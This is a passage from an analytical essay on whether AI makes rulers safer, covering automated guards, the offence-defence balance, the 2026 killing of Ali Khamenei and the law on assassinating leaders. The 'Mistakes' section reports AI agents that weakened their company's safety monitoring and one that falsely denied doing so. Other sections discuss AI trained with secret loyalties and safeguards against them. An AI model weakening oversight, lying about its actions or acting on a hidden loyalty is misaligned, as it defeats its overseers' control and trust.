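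Most of this research concerns loyalties that could help somebody seize a country. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm would require three conditions at once, including that the plotter can train the AI to be loyal. Killing one ruler would require much less. If an AI system guarded him, it might be enough for the system to have the narrow kind of loyalty that already exists in laboratories and is active only in certain circumstances.

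### Mistakes

Machines can also do harm without serving anyone. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have pursued their tasks too persistently, but it had no satisfying explanation.

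Two cases do not show how often this happens, and writing software is very different from guarding a door. An agent working on a computer can try many approaches to a task and may have permission to change the systems around it. Designers could restrict an armed robot to a few actions, test those thoroughly, and add a mechanical lock that no software can release. The OpenAI cases are hardly relevant to a simple sentry that detects movement and alerts a person.

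The more human judgement an automated guard replaces, the more the evidence from software applies to it. A machine meant to replace a human bodyguard would have to interpret spoken orders, recognise a threat it had never seen before, and decide whether an instruction to stand down was genuine. A system flexible enough to do this would probably use the same kind of AI as OpenAI's agents, and could misread an order in the same way.

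An automated guard would also have very little room for error. Suppose armed machines watch the invented ruler meet 50 people a day, or about 365,000 encounters in twenty years. If they mistook one harmless encounter in a million for an attack, there would be a 31% chance of at least one mistaken shooting, compared with a 38% chance of at least one real attack. The people at risk would be the ministers, generals and foreign guests whose support he most needs, and some of them might stop coming. A ruler therefore has a selfish reason to leave the decision to shoot with a person, even if that person might turn on him.

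### Assistance and replacement

A ruler who uses machines to assist human guards still depends on people, though perhaps on fewer of them. If sensors and robot patrols let 30 guards do the work of 120, he can choose the 30 more carefully and pay them better. But each guard then matters more, and a few resignations could leave him exposed.

Replacing guards with machines changes the relationship more deeply, but it does not simultaneously end the guards' power to refuse protection and their power to betray the ruler. Refusal lets guards bargain because they can threaten it openly and carry it out together. If human guards walk out, the ruler is unprotected that night, whereas machines keep working after their technicians walk out, until they break down or need an update. If, for example, that takes six months and the ruler can train new technicians in three, the strike would achieve nothing.

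Betrayal is harder to eliminate than refusal, because one technician with access to the machines could still turn them against the ruler or switch them off. But the technician could hardly threaten this to win a concession, any more than Stalin's guards could. A ruler might therefore stop needing his protectors' consent long before he was safe from them. That is bad for his subjects, because a traitor can only end his reign, not restrain him throughout it as guards who can refuse orders may.

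The ruler would be free of both powers only if machines also built, repaired, trained and supervised the guards, and he could be sure of their loyalty. Forethought's argument covers this case, but nothing in use in 2026 comes close to it. A ruler with fully automated guards would still need people to pay taxes, run ministries and fight wars, unless machines did that too.

### Safeguards and who can refuse them

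Forethought proposes that military AI should follow the law and refuse orders to break it. It also proposes dividing control, either by having different machines take orders from different officers or by requiring several people to approve before large groups of machines can act. It recommends that governments buy from several suppliers, have outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and fit a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

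Some of these rules would have to change for bodyguards. Most assassins are citizens, so a guard that could never fire on citizens would be of limited use, though it could still shield the ruler or raise the alarm. An attack may last only a second or two, too short for a committee to vote. Several people could instead approve the guard's standing instructions, such as whom it may treat as a threat and when it may leave the palace.

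Buying from several suppliers resembles the old practice of setting armed forces to watch one another. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of having delivered disloyal guards, and either set can stop the other. The chance that at least one set is disloyal rises to about 4%, but the chance that both are is only 0.04%. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If both built their guards on the same company's AI, a loyalty hidden in that AI could corrupt both sets, and the chance that both are disloyal could return to 2%. Forethought therefore recommends using AI from several projects as well as several manufacturers.

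The ruler commissions the guards, so he can reject these safeguards. He would probably welcome some of them, since audits and independent suppliers protect him from people who want to corrupt his guards. But guards that refuse unlawful orders, or that other people can switch off, protect the public from him, and whoever holds the off-switch could also leave him unprotected. Dillingham and colleagues describe the same conflict of interest in the US government and propose that Congress set up its own team to test AI for hidden loyalties. The agencies able to do this testing belong to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state but no reason to look for loyalty to itself.

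Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that a leader cannot change a supplier's terms of service alone, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. These are good reasons to adopt the rules early in a country where courts, legislators and companies can still refuse a leader's demands, but they offer little hope where one person already controls all three.

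Even in a democracy, a supplier's terms may have little effect once the machines are in use. Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm its robots. But Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Wilkinson that if immigration officers misused one, the company could not step in. The practical checks would be the officer holding the controller, how the government had set up the network, and any lawsuits or public pressure afterwards. An autocrat with obedient courts and automated controls would face none of these.

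A supplier could keep more power by making the guards depend on regular updates or remote approval, which it could withhold if a ruler misused the guards. A cautious autocrat would refuse these terms if he had an alternative. But few countries can build advanced AI, so many rulers would have to accept a foreign supplier's conditions. They would then need the consent of that supplier and the government that regulates it, rather than the consent of a palace guard.

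## Whether AI favours attackers or protectors

AI can help a ruler's enemies as well as his guards, so whether it makes him safer depends on which side gains more. Scholars of war study the same problem between states and call it the offence-defence balance.

### The balance for one person

For two armies, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For a ruler, the comparison is between what an attacker must spend for a given chance of killing him and what his protectors spend to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, write the ratio so that a higher number means an easier attack:

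ease of attack = protector's spending ÷ the least an attacker must spend for a given chance of success

Suppose that protection costs $100 million a year and an attacker would have to spend $20 million for a one-in-four chance of success. The ratio of the protector's spending to the attacker's is 5. If better methods raised the attacker's cost to $50 million at no extra cost to the protector, the ratio would fall to 2. Money is an imperfect measure, because a lone attacker may spend very little and expect to die. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that one can instead count everything each side gives up, weighted by that side's own values, though this is harder to measure.

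An army can lose a mile of ground and fight on, but a ruler's protectors fail if one assassin succeeds. They must keep him safe every day, while an attacker can wait for a good opportunity. The ruler's one large advantage over an army is that he can stay out of any place his guards cannot secure, whereas a country can't move its border away from a dangerous neighbour.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many meanings of "offense-defense balance" and, because there are so many, questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours overall. For rulers, the question makes more sense when asked about one kind of attacker at a time.

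### How the balance can reverse

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, the attacker tends to benefit at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader will go round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value.

Their simplest model concerns flaws in software. Attacker and defender search separately, and the attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not also found. If there are *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to end up with

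A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. With ten flaws, that is 1.6 if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten.

A ruler's protectors face a harsher version of this problem, because one usable opening may be enough to kill him. If there are ten openings and each side finds nine at random, the attacker has a 90% chance of finding the one the protectors missed.

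The table applies the model to an invented ruler with ten possible openings. His protectors find four times as many openings as a small group of plotters does, and the same number as a hostile foreign state. AI then improves everyone's ability to search by the same proportion.

| Openings the protectors close | Openings a small plot finds | Chance that the plot has a usable one | Openings a foreign state finds | Chance that the state has a usable one |
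|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, half the time | 40% | 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 4 | Over 99% |
| 8 | 2 | 38% | 8 | 98% |
| 10 | 2 or 3 | 0% | 10 | 0% |

The first improvement in AI helps the plotters, and the next helps the protectors. Neither has much effect on the foreign state, which remains almost certain to find a way in until the protectors have closed every opening. The same progress could therefore make a ruler much safer from his subjects but no safer from an equally capable government.

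A ruler can also reduce the number of openings for attack, which is why seclusion is attractive. If he stays in one fortified place and only four openings remain, protectors who can close four can close them all, even against the state.

The reversal requires that a ruler's protectors can cover every opening and that covering one stops any attack through it. These conditions may not hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender can meet them against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if he fired enough to fill the sky. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 90% of the time, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten. More spending on both sides then helps only the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance might eventually reverse in the defender's favour against large groups of drones, but they are far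 from certain.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the argument to companies facing hackers, points out that it assumes defenders will actually invest in defence. A head of state has every reason to do so, but a mayor or a junior minister may have no budget for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI built for defence can also speed up attacks, which may shift the balance unpredictably. These arguments are theoretical, and none was tested on attempts to kill leaders.

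### Individuals and small plots

Drone attacks were an early sign of how cheaper technology might help small groups. In August 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela as he addressed a military parade in Caracas. Maduro was unhurt, but seven soldiers were injured. Police arrested an opposition legislator, Juan Requesens, within days, and in 2022 a court sentenced him and 16 others to prison. In November 2021 a drone attack on the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, wounded several of his guards but did him no serious harm. Suspicion fell on militias aligned with Iran, so the attackers may not have been a small group.

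Both leaders survived, but about three-quarters of serious attempts on national leaders fail, so these two failures are weak evidence about whether drones make killing easier. Neither attack is known to have depended on AI.

The best argument that AI will help small plots comes from Machiavelli's observation that conspirators betray one another. A plotter who lacks a skill has to recruit someone who has it. If AI could supply the skill, he could work alone and tell nobody. A company that runs an AI service might notice and report him, as a human accomplice might, but nobody supervises how people use models they have downloaded.

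The best argument that AI favours protectors is that it makes mass surveillance cheap for a state, while a small plot cannot buy anything comparable. Even a lone attacker usually leaves some trace, and the state needs to catch him only once before he acts.

Together, these effects could easily favour either attackers or protectors. The invented ruler faces a yearly risk of 0.4% from outsiders, one in five of whom get past the police. Suppose that AI triples the number of people able to attack him, but better surveillance means that only one in twenty gets past. His risk falls to 0.3%. If AI also makes each attack 50% more likely to kill him, his risk rises to 0.45%, slightly above the original 0.4%. Nobody has measured any of these changes, so any confident claim that AI favours one side is a forecast.

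Whether AI favours attackers or protectors probably depends on the country. Attackers everywhere can get tools that help them, while courts and voters limit how closely a democracy may watch its citizens. AI could therefore make small plots more dangerous to a prime minister and less dangerous to a dictator.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

There is much more evidence about foreign states. On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli jets fired missiles at the compound in central Tehran where Ali Khamenei lived and worked. Iranian officials at first insisted that he had survived, according to Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026), but state television announced his death the next day.

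American intelligence helped to set the time of the strike. *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026), a New York Times report republished by the Irish Times, says that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and then learned that he would be at the compound that morning while senior officials met there. The two governments had planned to attack at night but changed the time to take advantage of the meeting.

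The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), first published in the Financial Times, reports that Israel had spent years collecting images from Tehran's traffic cameras and data from its phone networks. One Israeli intelligence official said "we knew Tehran like we know Jerusalem". On the day, this material indicated that the meeting was going ahead, but two people familiar with the operation said the Americans had something more concrete, a human source. The CIA declined to comment.

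Other news organisations confirm parts of this account. In an Associated Press report, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, Kang and Mednick (2026) cite two people who said hacked cameras were among several sources of intelligence. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR that the cameras had located Khamenei, according to Michigan Public's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026). Nearly all these people spoke anonymously, and they might have wanted to publicise a technical success or draw attention away from a spy.

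### What AI contributed

AI probably helped to sort the intelligence for the strike on Khamenei, but no public account shows that the strike depended on it. *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites Israeli officials who said that a new, classified AI system searched data from Iran for clues to leaders' whereabouts. The officials were describing the whole campaign, and the article does not tie the system to that strike. Omer Benjakob, an Israeli cybersecurity reporter, was making an informed guess when he told NPR that Israel had "used, or very likely used" data processing that most people would call AI.

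O'Connor (2026) is more definite in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writing that Maven, an American military system that uses AI to combine intelligence and help choose targets, assisted in striking more than 1,000 targets on the first day, including Khamenei. He gives no source. Some of the software in the Financial Times account may not have been AI in the modern sense. The account describes social network analysis, for example, which uses mathematics to work out who matters in a group from who deals with whom.

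People still made the final judgement. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm separately that a target is at the reported location. The human source may also have been enough without any software, since Khamenei's home and office were no secret and the attackers most needed to know when he would be there.

AI's clearest contribution was to save labour. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Associated Press that people once had to search hacked footage to find somebody, but AI can now do much of that work. This would matter most when a state is hunting many people at once. By late March 2026, the Israeli military said more than 250 senior Iranian officials had been killed since the first attack.

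Speed did not guarantee accuracy. An opening-day strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor, media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

### What Khamenei could have done

Khamenei might have survived if he had been in a bunker. One person told the Financial Times that he had two, and that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either. Israeli officials were still amazed a month later that he and his advisers had gathered above ground when war seemed so close. "Nobody can explain it," one told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Khamenei had mused in public about being killed, and some experts on Iran think he expected to die a martyr.

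The war of June 2025 offers a rough comparison. Khamenei hid throughout its twelve days and survived. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said afterwards that Israel would have killed him if it could, but he had gone deep underground and broken off contact with his commanders. Eight months later, the same enemies killed him when he was not hiding. This is good evidence that a ruler's choices affect the balance, but other things had changed too. President Trump claimed in June that he knew where Khamenei was and had chosen to spare him, and American intelligence improved after the war because analysts had seen how Khamenei behaved under pressure.

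Hiding does not always work against a determined state. Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, spent years in underground bunkers before Israeli bombs killed him in one in September 2024. AI is far less useful against someone who produces no data, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba has gone further than Nasrallah in avoiding electronics. In August 2026, Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026), citing The Times, reported that Israeli and American intelligence were relying on spies and leakers to learn where he was, or even whether he had survived.

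### Surveillance that exposes the ruler

Iran put up tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, and it uses facial recognition in the subway to identify women who are not wearing headscarves. A foreign enemy used this network, which was built to control the population, to track the government's leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a similar result with Iran's internet controls. The system that let officials cut off citizens' communications also carried the officials' own, which gave foreign spies more to collect.

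Iran's leaders had ample warning that Tehran's cameras were not secure. Hackers had broken into them repeatedly since 2021, and in September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament, said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at every intersection.

A ruler might reasonably accept this danger in peacetime. Suppose that surveillance cuts the invented ruler's yearly risk from outsiders from 0.4% to 0.1%. If no powerful state wants him dead, this makes him 0.3 percentage points safer and adds almost no other risk. Now suppose that he is close to war with a stronger state, which has a 20% chance of trying to kill him that year. If access to his cameras raises that state's chance of success from 30% to 50%, it adds 4 percentage points to his risk, more than ten times the reduction he gets from surveillance.

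There is better evidence that surveillance helped Israel than that it protected Khamenei from Iranians. Several news organisations have reported that Israel exploited Iran's cameras, although there was also a human source, so it is unclear how much difference the cameras made. A bomb in 1981 permanently damaged Khamenei's right arm, and no Iranian is known to have come as close to killing him in the 36 years he was supreme leader. But he also had a large guard, and the cameras arrived late in his reign. Iran used them mainly against protesters and women without headscarves.

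A better test would compare rulers who faced similar foreign enemies but had different amounts of surveillance at home. The Taliban's founder, Mullah Omar, evaded the United States in a country with very few cameras, which fits the idea. But he seems to have governed little while in hiding, and there are too few such rulers for a proper comparison.

Surveillance exposes a ruler only if an enemy can gain access to it, so the danger falls mostly on rulers who are weaker than their enemies. Maduro survived the 2018 drone attack, but American forces captured him in January 2026. Iran has not managed to kill Trump or his former aides, although South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026) reports that Iranian officials authorised attempts on them after Trump ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. A forecast from so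 few cases is uncertain, but if AI widens the gap between strong and weak states, the rulers of the strongest could become safer from everybody, while other rulers become safer from their own people and less safe from foreign governments.

A compromised system is also difficult to repair, because the ruler must rely on people who may have helped compromise it. In July 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the breach that had exposed the leadership "likely still exists", according to Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists* (2026). Outlook India's *Mojtaba Khamenei Orders Intelligence Shake-Up As Parliament Advances Ministry Overhaul Bill* (2026) reported that by late November Mojtaba Khamenei had ordered an overhaul of the intelligence services.

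## Laws against killing foreign leaders

A ruler who cannot hide from a stronger state may still survive if that state's government thinks killing him would be illegal or unwise. Laws against killing foreign leaders do not deter palace guards or lone gunmen, but they can deter some governments. They protect tyrants as well as good rulers because few governments would accept a rule that let their enemies decide who was a tyrant.

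### How the rule began

In *De jure belli* ("On the Law of War", 1598), the Italian jurist Alberico Gentili, who taught at Oxford, argued that a commander should not bribe an enemy ruler's subjects to kill him, send someone to kill him secretly, or even attack him openly while he was unarmed and far from the fighting. Gentili thought honourable enemies won by courage on the battlefield.

In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that a soldier may kill an enemy anywhere, even by slipping into his camp at night. But he ruled out using a killer who owed the victim loyalty, such as a subject, a vassal or one of the victim's own soldiers, partly because prominent people would otherwise live in too much danger. His rule thus barred foreign states from recruiting insiders, the attackers whom rulers find hardest to stop.

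Later codes kept the idea of treachery. Article 148 of the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, forbids declaring an enemy an outlaw whom any captor may kill without trial. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", for instance by pretending to surrender and then shooting. Under the U.S. Army's 1956 manual, this rule bans assassination and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", but not attacking a particular officer. The Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989) therefore denies that American pilots assassinated the Japanese admiral Yamamoto Isoroku when they shot down his plane in 1943.

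The ban on assassination forbids the murder of one king but allows the slaughter of thousands of his conscripts, which may seem odd. Thomas (2000) argues in *Norms and Security* that great powers upheld the ban because it served them. A poor state or a band of rebels can afford an assassin, but only a rich state can afford a large army. The ban therefore took a weapon away from the weak, while war, which favored the strong, remained legitimate.

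This is a better explanation of why the rule lasted than of why anybody believed in it. It also implies that strong states will lose interest in the rule once they can kill foreign leaders more easily than their enemies can kill theirs. As early as 2000, Thomas thought the norm might be declining, though he pointed to the spread of terrorism and guerrilla warfare rather than to better weapons.

### What the law allows now

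No worldwide treaty outright forbids killing a foreign leader. In *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the lawyer Margot Donzé names only one treaty that expressly mentions assassination, the African Union's founding act of 2000. A leader's protection comes mostly from more general rules.

The most important law is the UN Charter's ban on states using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) describes self-defence as a last resort against an armed attack, which rules out preventive war. Outside war, human rights law also forbids a state to kill anyone deliberately unless this is necessary to protect life from an immediate threat.

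Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs whom each side may attack. Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* explains that the only people who may be targeted are members of the armed forces and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting, for example by choosing what to bomb. A leader's fame and guilt make no difference. Saddam Hussein was a lawful target because he held the rank of field marshal. The British king is not a lawful target because he makes no military decisions, even though he is commander-in-chief and wears a uniform at ceremonies.

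Suppose a country has a prime minister who approves air strikes and a king who only opens parliament. The table shows whether a foreign state may deliberately kill each of them.

| | Prime minister | King |
|---|---|---|
| The two states are at peace | No | No |
| They are at war, and the attacker is defending itself | Yes | No |
| They are at war, and the attacker started it illegally | The laws of war allow it, but the war itself is illegal | No |

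In the last row, the pilot who kills the prime minister commits no war crime, although the pilot's government has broken the UN Charter. Lawyers judge soldiers' conduct separately from the legality of the war so that both armies must spare civilians and prisoners, whoever started it. If the aggressor's soldiers were criminals whatever they did, they would have less reason to obey the rules.

Experts disagree about when an enemy may attack a prime minister. Some say that one who regularly directs military operations as commander-in-chief belongs to the armed forces, so the enemy may kill him even while he sleeps. Others say he remains a civilian, and the enemy may attack him only while he is taking part in the fighting.

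A 1973 UN convention requires governments to prosecute or extradite anyone who attacks a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, but it protects these officials only when they are abroad. Donzé notes that a leader's "inviolability", the traditional protection of his person from other states, also seems to apply only abroad. A president therefore has more legal protection on a foreign visit than at home, where he depends on the general ban on force.

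### The American ban

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church reported that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of Congo. None of the CIA's own plots succeeded, according to the CIA lawyer Jonathan Fredman in *Covert Action, Loss of Life, and the Prohibition on Assassination*. Lumumba's other enemies killed him first. But the CIA had given arms to the dissidents who later killed Rafael Trujillo, the Dominican dictator. The committee found that the agency was carrying out policies approved at cabinet level, not acting on its own.

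Congress considered a law banning assassination but did not pass one. President Gerald Ford instead issued an executive order in February 1976 that forbade government employees to engage in "political assassination". Jimmy Carter's order of 1978 extended the ban to people acting on the government's behalf and dropped the word "political". Ronald Reagan kept Carter's wording in Executive Order 12333 (1981), which is still in force. Reagan's order also forbids indirect participation in anything it prohibits.

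None of the three orders defines assassination. In the late 1980s, CIA lawyers searched the records of Ford's administration for an explanation of "political assassination" and found nothing useful. The ban is also easy to lift, because a president can change or override an executive order at any time, as the law professor Geoffrey Corn pointed out to Washington Monthly (2026).

The missing definition mattered in Panama. In October 1989, Panamanian officers tried to overthrow the dictator Manuel Noriega. The press reported that Washington had refused to help them for fear of breaking the ban if Noriega died. The Justice Department later advised that the order did not necessarily forbid helping a violent coup, as long as the United States did not specifically intend to kill the leader. In December, President George H. W. Bush sent an army to remove Noriega, and the invasion killed hundreds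 of people. If the press reports were right, the case closely fits Thomas's argument, since a rule against killing one man still allowed a much deadlier invasion.

W. Hays Parks, an army lawyer, wrote the most influential interpretation of the ban in November 1989, and lawyers at the State Department, the CIA and the Justice Department agreed with it. Parks treated assassination as a kind of murder, so a lawful killing cannot be an assassination. On his reading, soldiers may kill enemy fighters in war, and in peacetime a president may order an attack on people who threaten Americans. Parks listed three grounds for self-defence: an actual attack, an imminent attack, and a "continuing threat". The third is by far the broadest, because a government can describe almost any lasting enemy as a continuing threat.

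Luca Trenta, a political scientist at Swansea University, thinks that presidents have worked around the ban from the beginning. In a reply to Donzé on Verfassungsblog, he and the legal scholar Sophie Duroy trace the ban to Ford's wish to head off a law that Congress would control. Because the ban was an executive order, later administrations could reinterpret it whenever it became inconvenient. In this account, their lawyers interpreted it to allow first arming rebels and supporting coups, then strikes on terrorists, and the Parks memorandum helped extend this practice of reinterpretation from the Cold War to the "war on terror". After 2001, officials also replaced the term "assassination" with "targeted killing".

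Fredman describes much of the same history as careful compliance. He writes that since 1975 the CIA has rarely if ever proposed a political assassination, and that its lawyers review any operation that might cost lives. Both descriptions could be accurate. The ban seems to have stopped the CIA from plotting to murder foreign presidents, but left the government free to cause deaths in ways that its lawyers didn't classify as assassination.

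### Tripoli, Baghdad and Soleimani

In April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin nightclub killed American soldiers. Reagan's administration blamed Libya, and ten days later American aircraft bombed targets there, including the compound where Muammar Gaddafi lived. The administration claimed self-defence against continuing terrorism and denied that it was trying to kill Gaddafi. Critics replied that the nightclub attack was over, which made the air strikes a reprisal rather than self-defence. The UN General Assembly condemned the strikes.

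American officials were still wary of naming a ruler as a target in September 1990, when the air force's chief of staff lost his job after suggesting that Saddam Hussein should be the focus of any air campaign. They were much bolder by March 2003, when the United States brought forward its invasion of Iraq to bomb a place where it believed Saddam was staying, but he survived. The US government justified the war by citing earlier Security Council resolutions on Iraq's weapons, while most critics, including the UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, said the council had never authorised it. They objected far more to the invasion than to the choice of target, since Saddam commanded the army his enemies were fighting.

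In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport. He was a senior official, though not the ruler, of a state with which the United States was not openly at war. Donald Trump's administration first said that he had been planning imminent attacks, then stressed that he was responsible for earlier American deaths. Agnès Callamard, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said that the United States had not produced enough evidence of an imminent threat. Even if his past attacks showed that he was dangerous, they could not show that killing him was necessary to stop another one.

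### The dispute over Khamenei

Israeli aircraft killed Ali Khamenei with the help of American intelligence. Two days later, Trump reported to Congress that the aims of the wider American strikes were to protect American forces and the homeland, keep the Strait of Hormuz open and defend allies including Israel (White House, 2026). The U.S. government (2026) called the campaign the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" in its letter to the Security Council. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) repeated that argument in April. Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, said Iran had left "no reasonable alternative" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

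If the war that began in June 2025 had never ended, the United States would not need to show that Iran was about to attack in February 2026. But a state could use this argument to resume any old war without warning. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, by a lawyer who has helped to draft such letters, found the American letter unconvincing. A response on Just Security to the April statement called it "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". A dissenting article there complained that critics were too certain about a complicated case. Iran and its enemies had been fighting on and off for years, but those years of fighting do not by themselves show that a new attack was necessary in February.

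Just Security's article on the targeting of Iranian leaders concludes that Khamenei was probably a lawful target once the fighting had begun, although the war itself was illegal. Iran's constitution gave him supreme command of the armed forces, and he had reportedly ordered specific operations, including an attack on American forces in 2020.

William Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, disagrees. In *Killing Khamenei* (2026), he argues that the strike started the war, so the attackers were relying on wartime rules that did not yet apply. He adds that if formal command of an army is enough to make a leader a lawful target, every head of state who holds it becomes one in any war.

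The law professor Aurel Sari had already answered the point about timing in Verfassungsblog's *Killing Khamenei* (2026), three months before Usher's article. On the usual view, the laws of war apply from the first shot. American missiles also seem to have hit other Iranian targets before the Israeli jets fired at Khamenei's compound. Sari's argument is stronger, but it doesn't help the United States much, because he too considers the whole attack an act of aggression.

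Usher reasons that if Khamenei's death was an assassination, the officials who supplied the intelligence broke the American ban's rule against indirect participation. A footnote in Parks's memorandum supports the government by accepting that a civilian head of state who commands the armed forces may be a lawful target. But Parks exempted only military action consistent with the UN Charter. If the attack broke the Charter, as most of these lawyers think, Parks's interpretation of the order, which the government favours, does not clearly protect the government. Usher wants the Justice Department to write down when it thinks the United States may target a head of state, and Congress to hold hearings.

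Some of the later strikes are harder to defend. On 3 March Israel reportedly bombed an office of the clerics who were choosing Khamenei's successor, and an Israeli defence official said the aim was to stop them. According to Just Security, the attack was probably unlawful if Israel was aiming at the clerics, because choosing a leader is not fighting. In mid-March Israel killed Ali Larijani, who had been negotiating indirectly with Washington. Usher considers this a breach of the old rule that protects negotiators. But the Hague article he cites protects an envoy who approaches under a white flag, and applying it to an official working in his own capital is a stretch.

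Usher was also troubled by how Israel made these decisions. Its defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that the army could kill any senior Iranian official without further approval from ministers. Israel had given up case-by-case approval, which forces someone in high office to take responsibility for each death.

No court is likely to settle these legal questions. The United States can veto action by the Security Council, which was also divided. Russia and China condemned only the American and Israeli strikes, while most other members mainly criticized Iran.

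### Whether a norm has died

*Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Duroy and Trenta 2026), a blog post, treats Khamenei's death as a break with the past. American governments hid their plots against Castro and presented the possible deaths of Gaddafi and Saddam as side effects of attacks on other targets. This was dishonest, but it showed that governments still thought assassination needed an excuse. In 2026 the attackers boasted instead, and Ware notes that Trump told ABC, "I got him before he got me".

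Duroy and Trenta argue that debating whether a victim deserved to die, rather than whether the killing was legal, makes the next killing easier to defend. Critics can check a legal claim against evidence of an imminent attack, but they have no similar test for whether someone deserved to die.

Donzé objected that international law had never contained a norm against assassination, so none could have died. Duroy and Trenta replied that by "norm" they meant a shared expectation about how states behave, which can weaken even if no treaty changes. The evidence for such an expectation is mostly indirect, such as secrecy, denials and the dismissal of a general. Governments might also have held back because killing a foreign ruler was difficult. If so, better intelligence and weapons explain part of the norm's apparent death.

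### Capturing Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, eight weeks before Khamenei's death, American forces raided Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration described the operation as an arrest with military support. But a state may not send troops into another country to arrest someone without that country's consent, so most international lawyers considered the raid a clear breach of the UN Charter.

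Maduro also claimed the immunity from foreign courts that a sitting head of state normally has. Washington replied that he was not the legitimate president, since it had refused to recognise him for years. American courts had accepted a similar argument about Noriega after the invasion of Panama. This argument revives the old distinction between usurpers and lawful rulers, except that a foreign government now decides who is a usurper. Donzé suspects that international law has often protected leaders less the further they seem to be from a liberal democratic ideal.

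Capturing a ruler removes him from power as surely as killing him does, but it spares his life and gives him a trial. It is probably harder than an air strike, because soldiers have to reach him and bring him out alive. Few states could do that to a guarded president, so capture favors powerful states even more clearly than air strikes do.

### Threats in return

Iran had sought revenge on Trump and his advisers since Soleimani's death, and Khamenei's death made its threats louder and more public. Crowds at Khamenei's funeral in July 2026 called on the government to kill Trump. The South China Morning Post reported that Israeli officials had given Trump's team intelligence about new Iranian plots against him shortly before he ended a ceasefire that week.

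Mojtaba Khamenei then wrote that vengeance "must inevitably be carried out", whether or not he lived to see it, according to Naharnet's *Iran supreme leader vows revenge for father's killing* (2026). He mentioned a list of criminals. The Tehran city government's newspaper, *Hamshahri*, published a picture of 13 people marked for revenge, though it isn't clear that this was the list he meant. The Week's *Who are the 13 world leaders in Iran's kill list?* (2026) names Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, among the 13, along with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Trump warned that a thousand missiles were "locked and loaded", according to Gulf News' *Iran draws up target list as supreme leader vows revenge* (2026).

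The reasoning that made Khamenei a lawful target would also apply to Trump. Just Security describes American presidents as civilians who routinely take a direct part in hostilities, so during a war an enemy could lawfully attack a president while he was taking part. But the Hague rule would still forbid an Iranian agent from winning a president's trust and then shooting him. Iran cannot easily send bombers to Washington, so it has few lawful ways to do what its enemies did, which is the imbalance Thomas described.

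In late November NBC News reported that American officials were debating whether to kill more Iranian leaders. Supporters thought more killings might let Trump end the war and show the surviving leaders that the United States could kill them "at any time" (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Debating Targeting Iran's Leaders*, 2026). Opponents warned that more killings would expose American officials to retaliation, harden the remaining leaders and make Washington less credible in talks (Hürriyet Daily News, *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran*). The NBC report relied on two unnamed sources. Neither side's reported arguments mentioned the executive order.

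### One life against many

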